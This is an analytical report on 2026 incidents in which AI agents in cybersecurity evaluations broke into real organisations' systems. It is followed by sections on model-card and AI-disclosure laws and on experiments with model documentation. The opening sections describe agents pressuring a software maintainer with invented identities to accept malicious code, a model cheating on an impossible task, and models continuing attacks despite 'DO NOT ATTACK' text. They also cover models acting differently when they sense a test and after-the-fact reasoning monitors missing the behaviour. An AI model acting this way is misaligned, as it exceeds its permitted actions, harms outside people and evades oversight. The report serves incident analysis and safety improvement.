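The agents directed these actions at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 was probably much worse than the others, as the table suggests, but nine runs out of 43 is not a reliable rate. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

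AISI, the operator here, knew the conditions that made the actions possible because it had chosen them. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks so that it could measure the most the models could do. It hadn't told the agents to stay off the open internet or leave people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed those instructions. Nobody monitored the runs as they happened. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It also did not foresee how severe the agents' actions would be.

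UK AISI had at least one warning from its own work. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which was online by 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, reports that every model AISI had tested for cheating attempted it some of the time. A configuration mistake made one of those tests impossible to solve. The model kept trying until it was running code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and it set off a security alert.

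The July test shared some conditions with the earlier incident. The agent had open internet access, and in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt led it to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But the earlier model had targeted AISI, and AISI responded by strengthening its own systems, which did not protect software maintainers elsewhere.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing filters. That is easier to say afterwards, and AISI points out that evaluators commonly used such settings. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research, quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, calls the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", although he thinks purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. AISI knew how to restrict an agent's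 access, since it already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

### What Anthropic had already published

Anthropic had published the system card for Mythos 5 more than six weeks before the runs. In September, after examining a separate set of incidents in its own tests, Anthropic identified two faults in its models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic said earlier system cards had described milder forms of both. For example, Fable 5 had reasoned its way into fixing prices in a business test after calling the practice unethical, and a forerunner of Mythos 5 had searched for users' credentials.

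So this general kind of conduct had been recorded before, but not at this severity. Anthropic acknowledges that it found no warning of misalignment this severe in its audits before release. It had never tried a cyber test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality. There had been a hint that short tests would miss the worst behaviour. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported in April that that forerunner's most concerning conduct appeared only after the company had started using it internally, and that long runs on a network were hard to test quickly.

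A tester who read about the price-fixing would have had to see its relevance to a hacking exercise. A warning like "If this model can't solve the task within the rules, it may break them, so don't leave the internet open" would have been much more useful. AISI's post on the incident doesn't mention the system cards, so it is unclear whether anyone who planned the runs had them in mind.

### A false statement about internet access

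On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases the search found in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. In August the company found a fourth, from January. A later scan, which began with 481 million transcripts, found no others of similar severity.

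In all four cases the prompt told the model it was in a simulation without internet access. But the test environments, which an outside firm called Irregular had built, were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection.

Anthropic was the operator of Irregular's environment, but knowledge about the test setting did not reach it, and it gave its models false information. Receiver synthesis, the hospital practice of repeating the message back, would probably not have helped, because each company would have confirmed what both believed. Somebody needed to test the connection. Nobody outside raised the alarm, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions.

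The false statement gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise, but they didn't all respond the same way. Anthropic later replayed parts of the runs, sometimes changing the evidence the model saw.

| Model | In the incident | In the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that its target was a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise, and continued | Attacked much less often when clues indicated that nobody had authorised it |
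| Claude Mythos 5 | Saw signs of the real internet, concluded that it was in a simulation, and continued | Changed little until the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Thought it was on a copy of the internet, then realised its target was real and stopped | Usually continued, so the stop may have been luck |

Accurate information would therefore have helped with Opus 4.7, but the same correction might have made little difference to Mythos 5.

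### Handoff, containment or behaviour

Anthropic first judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). By September it had revised that view, conceding that it had relied too much on what Claude had written about its own beliefs when the evidence available to the model suggested otherwise. An operator who read only the July post would have an outdated explanation and the wrong number of incidents.

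Poor containment is the most direct explanation for the incidents, since a closed network would have prevented Anthropic's four and AISI's. It can't be the full explanation, because OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes and that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. The type of monitoring also matters. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, the ones that block actions live reliably caught the behaviour. Another type, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

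Better documents from the developer would probably not have been enough. In Anthropic's incidents, the developer ran the test itself, with its system cards and all its unpublished results available, and still relied on a single layer of protection, so AISI could have made the same mistake even with that information.

The false statement about the internet cannot explain all of the misbehavior either. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and Mythos 5 misbehaved there too.

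In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), who work at AISI, replayed the worst of AISI's runs in October with a simulated internet to see how much the model's own behaviour contributed. They edited the agent's summary of its work so far to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then either let the agent continue or asked it about the situation.

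With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every observed run. With those edits plus a section containing the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

The plain instruction made a much bigger difference than the facts. The sample is small, and the researchers tested the instruction only on top of the 16 edits, so it might have less effect by itself. They also note that such limits would normally be in the prompt, where a model might follow them more reliably. Even so, three attacks in 25 is far too many for an operator relying on a written limit.

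Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The gap depended partly on the wording of the question, and was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. This is direct evidence that questioning a model can miss what it does as an agent. For example, an operator who asked Mythos 5 about the ethics of attacking a stranger would have got a reassuring answer.

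Newer models did better, but the two organisations explain this differently. In Anthropic's own replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, versus roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic hypothesises that it has improved its training. Järviniemi and colleagues saw no attacks from the later Opus 5.5, but suspect this was partly because the model more often recognised that its alignment was being tested. Both explanations could be true, and a simulated test can't easily separate them. AISI and Anthropic have both arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to review their incidents. Anthropic's agreement runs for at least eight weeks and lets its staff share confidential information.

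On the evidence so far, AISI's incident was mainly a failure of containment and of model behaviour. The relevant knowledge was largely AISI's own, since it had seen a model go outside its limits but kept a risk judgement made for weaker models. Anthropic's incidents did include a handoff failure, but the lost information was a fact about a test environment. None of these incidents is a clear case of a developer's warning failing to reach an operator.

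### Rules for testers and for everyone else

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI's cyber tests no longer include open internet access by default. AISI is also adding live monitoring and checks that a task is solvable. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), UK AISI holds that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

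Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) sets out practices, based on the company's experience, for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Comparing these practices with three problems from the system cards shows how far Anthropic has turned its warnings into instructions.

| Problem described in the system cards | What the practices ask testers to do |
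|---|---|
| The model argues itself into a harmful act | State the limits in the prompt, as instructions |
| The model takes harmful steps to finish a task | Close the network by default, check that the task is solvable, and end any run that goes out of scope |
| The model recognises a test and acts accordingly | Nothing |

Testers need to know about the last omission, even though it is understandable. The practices are meant to prevent harm during a test, not to help anyone interpret the results.

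Anthropic recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody has left the connection open. A statement that there is no access can be false, as it was in Irregular's environments, and it doesn't specify what the model is allowed to do if it finds a connection.

These practices don't apply to customers of safeguarded models such as Fable 5. Anthropic exempts them because Fable 5's filters block cyberattacks and, in the company's tests, would have stopped the three incidents it examined in depth. It also thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. In August, Anthropic was still preparing a version of the practices for partners with access to Mythos 5.

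That covers hacking, but there is no reason to expect a filter for cyberattacks to catch price-fixing. A retailer that lets an agent set prices could borrow from the testers' rules by writing "Never agree prices with a competitor" in the prompt and checking the agent's messages. It should also give the agent a way to abort its task. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to do so.

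## Legal duties to inform operators in the United States and the European Union

Anthropic decided for itself what to tell the organisations that test its models, but in some fields the law gives developers less choice. Since January 2025, American companies that sell hospital record software have had to describe its predictive tools, but that duty ends on 28 December 2026. The European Union's AI Act covers many more kinds of AI and also puts duties on operators, but the EU has postponed most of the rules that an operator would notice.

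### What American hospitals can look up

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, certifies software for patient records. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all acute care hospitals outside the federal system use certified software (California Department of Justice, 2026).

In January 2024, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), a rule better known as HTI-1, added conditions for software that includes predictive tools, such as a readmission score or Epic's sepsis alert. For each tool, the software company has to provide 31 "source attributes", which work as a model card. Users can see them on the screen, drill down to them or follow a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). ONC's *Decision support interventions*, a guide for software companies,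 adds that the duty covers tools built by someone else if the company supplies them as part of its certified product. A hospital therefore doesn't have to track down the original developer.

The table sorts the 31 attributes by kind of knowledge. Its entries describe a hypothetical tool that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital.

| Kind of knowledge | What the company has to describe | Attributes | Invented entry |
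|---|---|---|---|
| Intended-use limits | Purpose, patients, users, role in the decision, uses to avoid | 5 | "For adults leaving a medical ward. It helps nurses choose whom to phone. Don't use it to decide who can go home." |
| Known failure modes | Known risks, unsuitable settings and limitations | 1 | "Scores are too low for people who usually go to another hospital, because the tool can't see those visits." |
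| Evaluation caveats | Training data, steps against bias, outside tests, measured accuracy | 15 | "AUC 0.74 at the four hospitals that supplied the training data and 0.66 at a fifth." |
| Keeping current | Monitoring, local results and updates | 6 | "We check accuracy once a year. We have no results from your hospital." |
| Background | Developer, funder and type of output | 4 | "The output is a percentage. We paid for the work ourselves." |

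HTI-1 is strong on evaluation caveats. It covers outside tests, which most of Epic's briefs had left out. If nobody has done such a test, the company may state that the information isn't available, but even that statement gives the hospital a reason to run its own test.

Only one of the 31 attributes covers known failures, and it also covers unsuitable settings and general limitations. A company could fill it in with "may be less accurate in some patients" without mentioning any failure it had seen.

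### Why ONC is dropping the requirement

ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) proposed removing the attributes. ONC published it on 29 December 2025, when the duty had applied for about a year. The proposal and the final rule that followed are both known as HTI-5.

The California Department of Justice quotes ONC's four reasons to answer them. ONC argued that most clinical users lack the time and technical background to engage with the attributes. It also said that no published research showed that the attributes had helped hospitals evaluate or use AI. It pointed out that companies selling similar tools outside the certification programme have no such duty, which certified companies called "unacceptable". Finally, ONC expected developers to innovate more without the burden.

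ONC's proposal relied on a lack of evidence of use. The agency knew of nothing public to indicate that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator has accessed, recorded, or modified" an attribute.

The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared on 28 October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a critical commentary, lists ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Gayed's *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (2026), an investor newsletter that welcomes the change, reports much the same about clinicians. Neither source gives figures for how often anyone opened a card.

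*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) puts the savings from the whole rule at $108.1 million a year. The rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others, so this estimate doesn't show what the cards cost.

The removal takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress. The duty applies until then, but a company has little reason to improve a card it can delete in a few weeks.

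ONC is probably right about clinicians, since a doctor on a night shift isn't going to read 31 entries about a readmission score. Judging the cards by whether clinicians used them is also fair, because ONC had promoted the cards to them. Its leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (December 2024) urged clinicians to tell their leadership and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!"

### Who was supposed to read the cards

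Nonalgorithmic reports that most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the cards, and that some argued the real readers are a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. These teams can read a card before the hospital turns a tool on, and later compare the results with the supplier's promises. The certification criterion fits this argument. Under ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the software lets "a limited set of identified users" activate predictive tools, and those users most need to know what they are activating.

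If the commenters are right, counting how often clinicians open the cards would be a poor test of whether the cards are useful. A hypothetical hospital has 20 predictive tools, each with one card, and a committee of eight people who each read every card once, making 160 openings. If 1,000 clinicians each work 200 shifts that year and never open a card, the software records fewer than one opening per 1,000 shifts. That rate would make the cards look useless, even though every committee member had read all of them.

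ONC's statement about use is weaker still, because it shows only that nobody had published evidence. Software companies could have counted how often users opened the cards, and ONC could have asked them to. The period was also short, and hospitals had bought many of the tools they used in 2025 before the cards existed, so a committee may have had no occasion to open one. Even a high count would not have shown that users learned anything from the cards before switching on the tools.

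California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began an inquiry into hospital algorithms in August 2022. Many hospitals told his office that they relied on the supplier's own judgement that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that they generally had little insight into how suppliers built their models. These answers show a need for information, but they don't show whether hospitals act on the cards. The inquiry began more than two years before the cards became compulsory, and the letter doesn't describe a hospital that used a card to reject or restrict a tool.

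The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. People who join such a group are likely to say this, and saying it doesn't show that they would read a model card. The letter's report that 36 health systems were using the coalition's own model cards is better evidence of demand. Bonta proposes improving the cards that people find hard to use. ONC could have tried a one-page version for committees, with the known failures at the top.

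Bonta's most practical objection concerns the nondiscrimination rule, which requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use inputs such as race, sex or age. The cards give hospitals that information, and ONC's own leaflet listed help with this rule among the benefits. After 28 December, hospitals will still have to make these efforts, even though suppliers will no longer be required to provide the information.

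ONC had also planned to drop all 13 privacy and security criteria, but kept them after most commenters objected. Gayed reports that small and rural providers were the most worried, because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract. Gayed defends treating these criteria differently by arguing that buyers cannot easily verify security themselves, but a rural hospital can't easily verify a model's training data either.

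### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include tools for recruitment, credit scoring and some police work, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. The Act uses the word "provider" for the developer.

Article 13 requires the developer to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The developer must state the system's intended purpose, how accurate it was in tests, and what could make it less accurate. The instructions must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 13 therefore covers all three kinds of knowledge, and its requirement to disclose known failures is stronger than HTI-1's. However, developers will have trouble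 making the instructions both concise and complete, and those that fear a fine will probably put completeness first.

Article 26 has no counterpart in HTI-1. It requires the deployer to use the system according to the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that following the instructions could still create a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the developer and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the developer, before anyone else.

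Suppose a developer sells a bank a recruitment tool and warns in the instructions that it underrates applicants with career breaks and that a recruiter should read those applications in full. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the bank would have to give somebody the time and authority to do that. If the tool also underrated applicants with foreign degrees, the bank would have to report this once it saw the risk. The developer and the bank could each face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for neglecting their duties.

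Under Article 25, operators also take on the developer's duties if they substantially modify a high-risk system or change the purpose of an ordinary one so that it becomes high-risk. A company that turned a general office chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would have to write the instructions itself.

For police face searches, Article 26 prohibits decisions with adverse legal effects on a person if they are based solely on the software's output. Because of the word "solely", a detective can comply by adding a lineup, a gap that Detroit closed in its own rules in 2024.

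These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their developers change the design significantly. Suppliers therefore have some incentive to sell early and avoid significant design changes.

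### Companies that build on general-purpose models

Article 53 of the Act covers an earlier handoff, requiring the laboratory that trains a general-purpose model to inform the company that builds a product on it. The EU did not postpone this duty, which has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine laboratories that breach it. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

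The laboratory must give such companies enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum information required.

| Kind of knowledge | What Annex XII requires |
|---|---|
| Intended-use limits | Intended tasks, the types of system the model can go into, the acceptable use policy and the licence |
| Evaluation caveats | The type and origin of the data, where applicable, but no test results |
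| Known failure modes | No specific item |
| Technical details | Architecture, size, input and output formats, and what the model needs to run |

A laboratory could answer every item on this list without describing a single failure. It would still have to meet the general requirement about limitations, but a regulator would find that much harder to check than whether an item has been left blank. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to document their evaluations in detail, but they must provide that documentation to the regulator on request, not to the company building the product.

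The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help laboratories comply. It contains a Model Documentation Form, which marks which items should go to the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Details of training compute and energy use, for instance, are for the authorities. The form follows the Act's annexes closely, so it has no field for observed failures either.

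Laboratories that sign the code's transparency chapter publish a contact address and promise to answer companies' requests for further information, normally within 14 days. For example, a company building a medical chatbot could ask how the model performs in Malay. That is more than most people who download a model get, but the company has to think to ask. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still binds both companies.

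The duty to inform companies under Article 53 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply to most models released under free and open-source licences. Lawmakers assumed that openness supplies the information, but publishing a model's parameters doesn't show anyone how it fails, and the model cards on Hugging Face often don't either.

The laboratory's duty under Article 53 also covers only the company that builds the chatbot, not a hospital that buys it. The hospital would depend on the company to pass on the warnings, and the company will have no duty under Article 13 until 2027 or 2028, and then only if the chatbot counts as high-risk.

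### Colorado's shorter law

Colorado passed the broadest American law of this type in 2024. The law would have required developers of AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to tell deployers about harmful uses, known limitations, how they had tested the system, and how to monitor it. If a developer learned, for example from a bank using its system, that the system had probably caused discrimination, it would have had to warn all known deployers within 90 days.

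The legislature delayed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May, before it took effect. The new law, which starts on 1 January 2027, still requires developers to give deployers documentation on intended uses and known limitations. It drops the requirements for deployers to run risk-management programmes and carry out yearly impact assessments, which would have given them a reason to read that documentation.

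### Contracts and liability

For American hospitals, much of this is now left to contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into every purchase agreement and to ask for them again with each update. A contract could go further than HTI-1 did by requiring the supplier to report failures that other customers find, let the hospital test an update before it goes live, and pay for harm from a fault that the supplier knew about but did not disclose. A large hospital group might get these terms, but a small one will probably get the supplier's standard contract, which is likely to limit the supplier's liability.

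A customer as powerful as Medicare can check its AI vendors' decisions and demand compliance. In its six-state pilot, AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' reviews raised the figure to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). These weren't necessarily all errors, since a cautious system might pass any doubtful case to a person, but Medicare had the records to see the difference. It didn't publish its demands, which became known through a lawsuit.

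Contracts can also make it hard for people harmed by a system to tell who is responsible. The EU limits this through a new directive on product liability, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, and no contract can remove that right. Courts will consider the product's instructions when they decide whether it was defective, so a developer that leaves out a known danger risks having to pay compensation. The directive covers only products that reach the market after that date, and companies can still agree how to divide the cost between themselves.

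### Who writes, reads, acts and reports

| Law | Who must write | Who must read | Who must act | Who must report back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 | Record software company | Nobody | The same company, by managing the tool's risks | Nobody |
| EU Articles 13 and 26, from December 2027 at the earliest | Developer | Deployer, in effect, because it must follow the instructions | Deployer | Deployer, to the developer and authorities |
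| EU Article 53, in force | Developer of the general-purpose model | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Colorado's 2024 law, never in force | Developer | Deployer, in effect, to assess the system's impact | Both | Both, to the attorney general |

HTI-1 covered writing and delivering the cards but did not require anyone to read them. ONC is now dropping these requirements, largely because people did not read the cards. ONC could have kept the cards and asked hospitals to name someone to read each one before the tool went live, but that would have put a new burden on hospitals, which a deregulatory rule was unlikely to do.

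The EU's rules for high-risk systems are the best designed of the four, because they still apply after a warning is delivered and give the operator a reason to send information back. Even these rules don't require the developer to check that the operator has understood the instructions, so an operator that misreads them can follow them in good faith and still use the system wrongly.

### Whether any of these laws has reduced failures

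No published study shows that any of these laws has reduced failures. ONC acknowledged this about HTI-1 in its proposal and treated it as a reason for removal, but one year was hardly enough time to tell whether the rule worked. The last large survey of how often American hospitals test their predictive tools dates from 2024, before the cards became compulsory, so nobody can say whether the cards led to more local testing. Colorado's old law and the EU's high-risk rules have had no chance to work. Article 53 has applied for 16 months, but nobody seems to have measured whether companies that receive the documents build safer products.

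The EU's delay at least gives researchers a year to count how often recruitment tools go wrong before Articles 13 and 26 apply to those tools. Researchers would have to do this themselves, because deployers won't have to report serious incidents until the rules start. Once reporting begins, the official number of incidents is likely to rise at first, even if the tools are getting safer.

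## Experiments on model documentation and warnings about AI errors

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States assumed that operators with better information would use AI systems more safely. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption, some by checking whether people found a document or noticed the problem it described, and others by measuring whether people made better decisions. None of the experiments below measured whether anyone was harmed.

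Experiments are also scarce compared with proposals. Of the 37 documentation schemes that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed, only eight came with evidence of how they worked in practice. Most of the others came with a form filled in for a dataset or a model, which shows only that the form can be completed.

### Finding the document

For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues wrote model cards for 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had no card, or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. They compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

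They uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models. A simple average over all 42 models gives a rise of about 12%, nearly all of it from the later batch.

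Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. This is hard to accept, because the comparison models were measured over the same holiday, which also fell within the later batch's three weeks. With so few models, chance could explain much of the difference between the batches.

Even a solid rise in downloads would be weak evidence of safety, since people may download a model for the working code example in its new card. And if a card warns that a medical model gives bad advice in Malay, clinics in Malaysia ought to download it less, so a drop in downloads could be the best sign that somebody read the warning.

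### Noticing the problem

Winecoff and Bogen describe the experiment that Boyd ran with 23 practitioners in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020). Boyd tested a datasheet, which describes a training dataset rather than a finished model. Each participant received a jewellery chain's plan to recognise repeat thieves and "suspicious behavior" on its security cameras, along with 171 photos of faces. Boyd chose the photos so that about 89% of the people in them appeared white and 71% appeared male. A system trained on such photos would probably be less accurate for women and for people who are not white.

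Eleven participants, chosen at random, also got the datasheet. Everyone spent about 25 minutes thinking aloud while planning the project.

Ten of the 11 participants given a datasheet opened it. Three complained that it was long and moved on to something else, but all three came back to it when they had questions. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet. In groups this small, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. Four of the seven raised their first problem while reading the datasheet, which is more persuasive than the difference between the groups.

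The datasheet made this fairly easy. It stated that the photos reflected a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people in them might not have agreed to publication. Developers seldom disclose such problems this frankly in their model cards.

Boyd then interviewed the participants, ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues. By the end of the interviews, all 12 people without a datasheet had named at least one issue. The only participant who named none had a datasheet but never opened it. An operator could therefore get some of the benefit of a datasheet by adding a question such as "Who could this system harm, and how?" to its approval form.

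Participants who noticed a problem didn't always come up with a good plan. Two thought of darkening the faces of light-skinned people. One dropped the idea after realising that facial features also differ, and the other planned to automate it. All four participants who suggested finding a different dataset had the datasheet, which is encouraging, but the experiment ended before anyone built anything.

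### Preferring a layout

Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, tried to make model cards easier to use. They collected 217 kinds of information from the documents of 240 projects and arranged them in eight sections, including data, model use, and performance and limitations. They then showed three existing documents, alongside versions in the new layout, to 23 volunteers who build or use language models.

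The volunteers chose the new layout as quicker to understand in 58 of 62 answers, and as the version they would consult in 61 of 63. For BioGPT, a medical model, all 21 who answered chose it on both questions.

But nobody timed the volunteers or tested them on what they had read. They had seen a briefing on the new layout beforehand, and everyone saw the documents in the same order. Yang and colleagues call this a pilot study and warn against treating it as definitive evidence that people would work better.

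A model card that is quicker to read may be a worse one, since the easiest way to cut reading time is to leave out the model's failures. Reader preference is also a weak measure, because a reader can like a card's clear headings and still miss the one warning that applies to the job.

The layout's scoring system has a related fault. To tell developers when a section is complete enough, Yang and colleagues weight each item by the share of the 240 projects that documented it, so rarely documented items count for almost nothing. In their worked example, a section passes with 16% of the available weight, and the average pass mark across the eight sections is about an eighth. A developer could probably pass the section on performance and limitations by reporting common test scores, without describing any known failures. Yang and colleagues say the weights measure how common an item is, not how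 important it is, but a developer in a hurry will see only that the section has passed.

### Warnings at the moment of decision

An operator mostly wants to know whether a warning leads to better decisions. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 online workers in the United States. Each worker classified 30 items of a single kind, either hotel reviews (genuine or fake), satellite images, or birds. The researchers randomly assigned workers to work alone, to see an AI's answers, or to see the answers with descriptions of where the AI tends to fail. Each description appeared only beside the items it applied to. A typical description read "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

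The researchers wrote the answers in advance instead of using a real AI. They made 19 of 20 answers correct for ordinary items, but only two of five in one weak group and one of five in another.

| Task | Weak groups | Accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with working alone | Compared with AI and no descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Short reviews; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points higher (6 to 22) | No significant difference |
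| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | About 8 points higher (0 to 16) | No significant difference overall, but better on the woodpeckers |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The gains in the table's third column are partly due to the AI, which was usually right. The last column isolates the effect of the descriptions, and its overall results are disappointing. But the experiment had only about 25 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

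The woodpecker results are the best evidence for specific warnings. The AI got four of the five woodpeckers wrong, and people who saw its answers without a description did worse on these birds than people who had no AI. The description removed that disadvantage, since people could tell the two kinds of woodpecker apart once they had a reason to look.

With the hotel reviews, the descriptions made no difference to people's accuracy on the reviews they described. This is odd because a review can only be genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Somebody who knew nothing about hotels could have got 26 of 30 right (87%) by following the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversing its answer on the flagged ones. All three groups averaged less than the 73% that the AI scored by itself. Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions failed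 because people didn't know what to do with them. An instruction to choose the opposite answer might have worked much better.

For the satellite images, people were already about 90% accurate and caught the AI's mistakes on their own. Warnings seem most useful when people would otherwise miss a mistake but can correct it once they know about it.

These results don't transfer easily to a model card. The workers saw each description beside the item it applied to, whereas someone who reads a model card may have to remember it months later and recognise the case when it comes up. The researchers also told everyone who saw the AI's answers that it was 90% accurate, although it got only 73% of their items right. If they had given the true figure, people might have checked more carefully, and the descriptions might have added less.

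Workers who saw the descriptions did not rate the AI as significantly more helpful or trustworthy than workers who saw only its answers did, so a developer who relied on a satisfaction survey would have missed the descriptions' effect on the woodpecker results.

### Training before use

Training can help people remember a warning and recognise when it applies. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) built short lessons from data on where people had trusted an AI too much or too little. In each lesson, the user answered a question with the AI's help and learned who had been right. The user then read a description of the wider group of cases, such as quiet highways at night, with advice to use or ignore the AI's answer in those cases. At the end, users repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

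The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photos with help from an image model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model now long out of date. Some groups also saw the advice on the screen while they worked. Each group in the traffic-light task had 50 people.

| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
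|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after training | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and advice on screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, after training, and advice on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Training raised accuracy on traffic lights by a statistically significant 5.4 points but did not improve accuracy on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons it didn't help on the exam. GPT-3.5 was so much better than the participants that they had little to gain from overruling it, and its one-sentence explanations often included signs of uncertainty, so people already knew when to be careful.

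Why the training worked is less clear. Another group practised on traffic-light cases selected by a different method, without reading the descriptions, and scored 80.4%. The researchers take this as a sign that practice wasn't the whole reason for the gain, but the two-point gap between the two kinds of training is small enough to be due to chance.

Everyone in the experiment, trained or not, had also read a short card about the AI that closely resembled a model card. For the traffic lights, it listed the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on particular kinds of photo, including only 62% for those with one to four lights. People who had only this card did slightly worse with the AI than the AI did alone. Because every group had the card, this result doesn't prove that the card was useless. But people who also had the training did better than those with only the card, so a developer that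 sends only a card can't expect the same gain.

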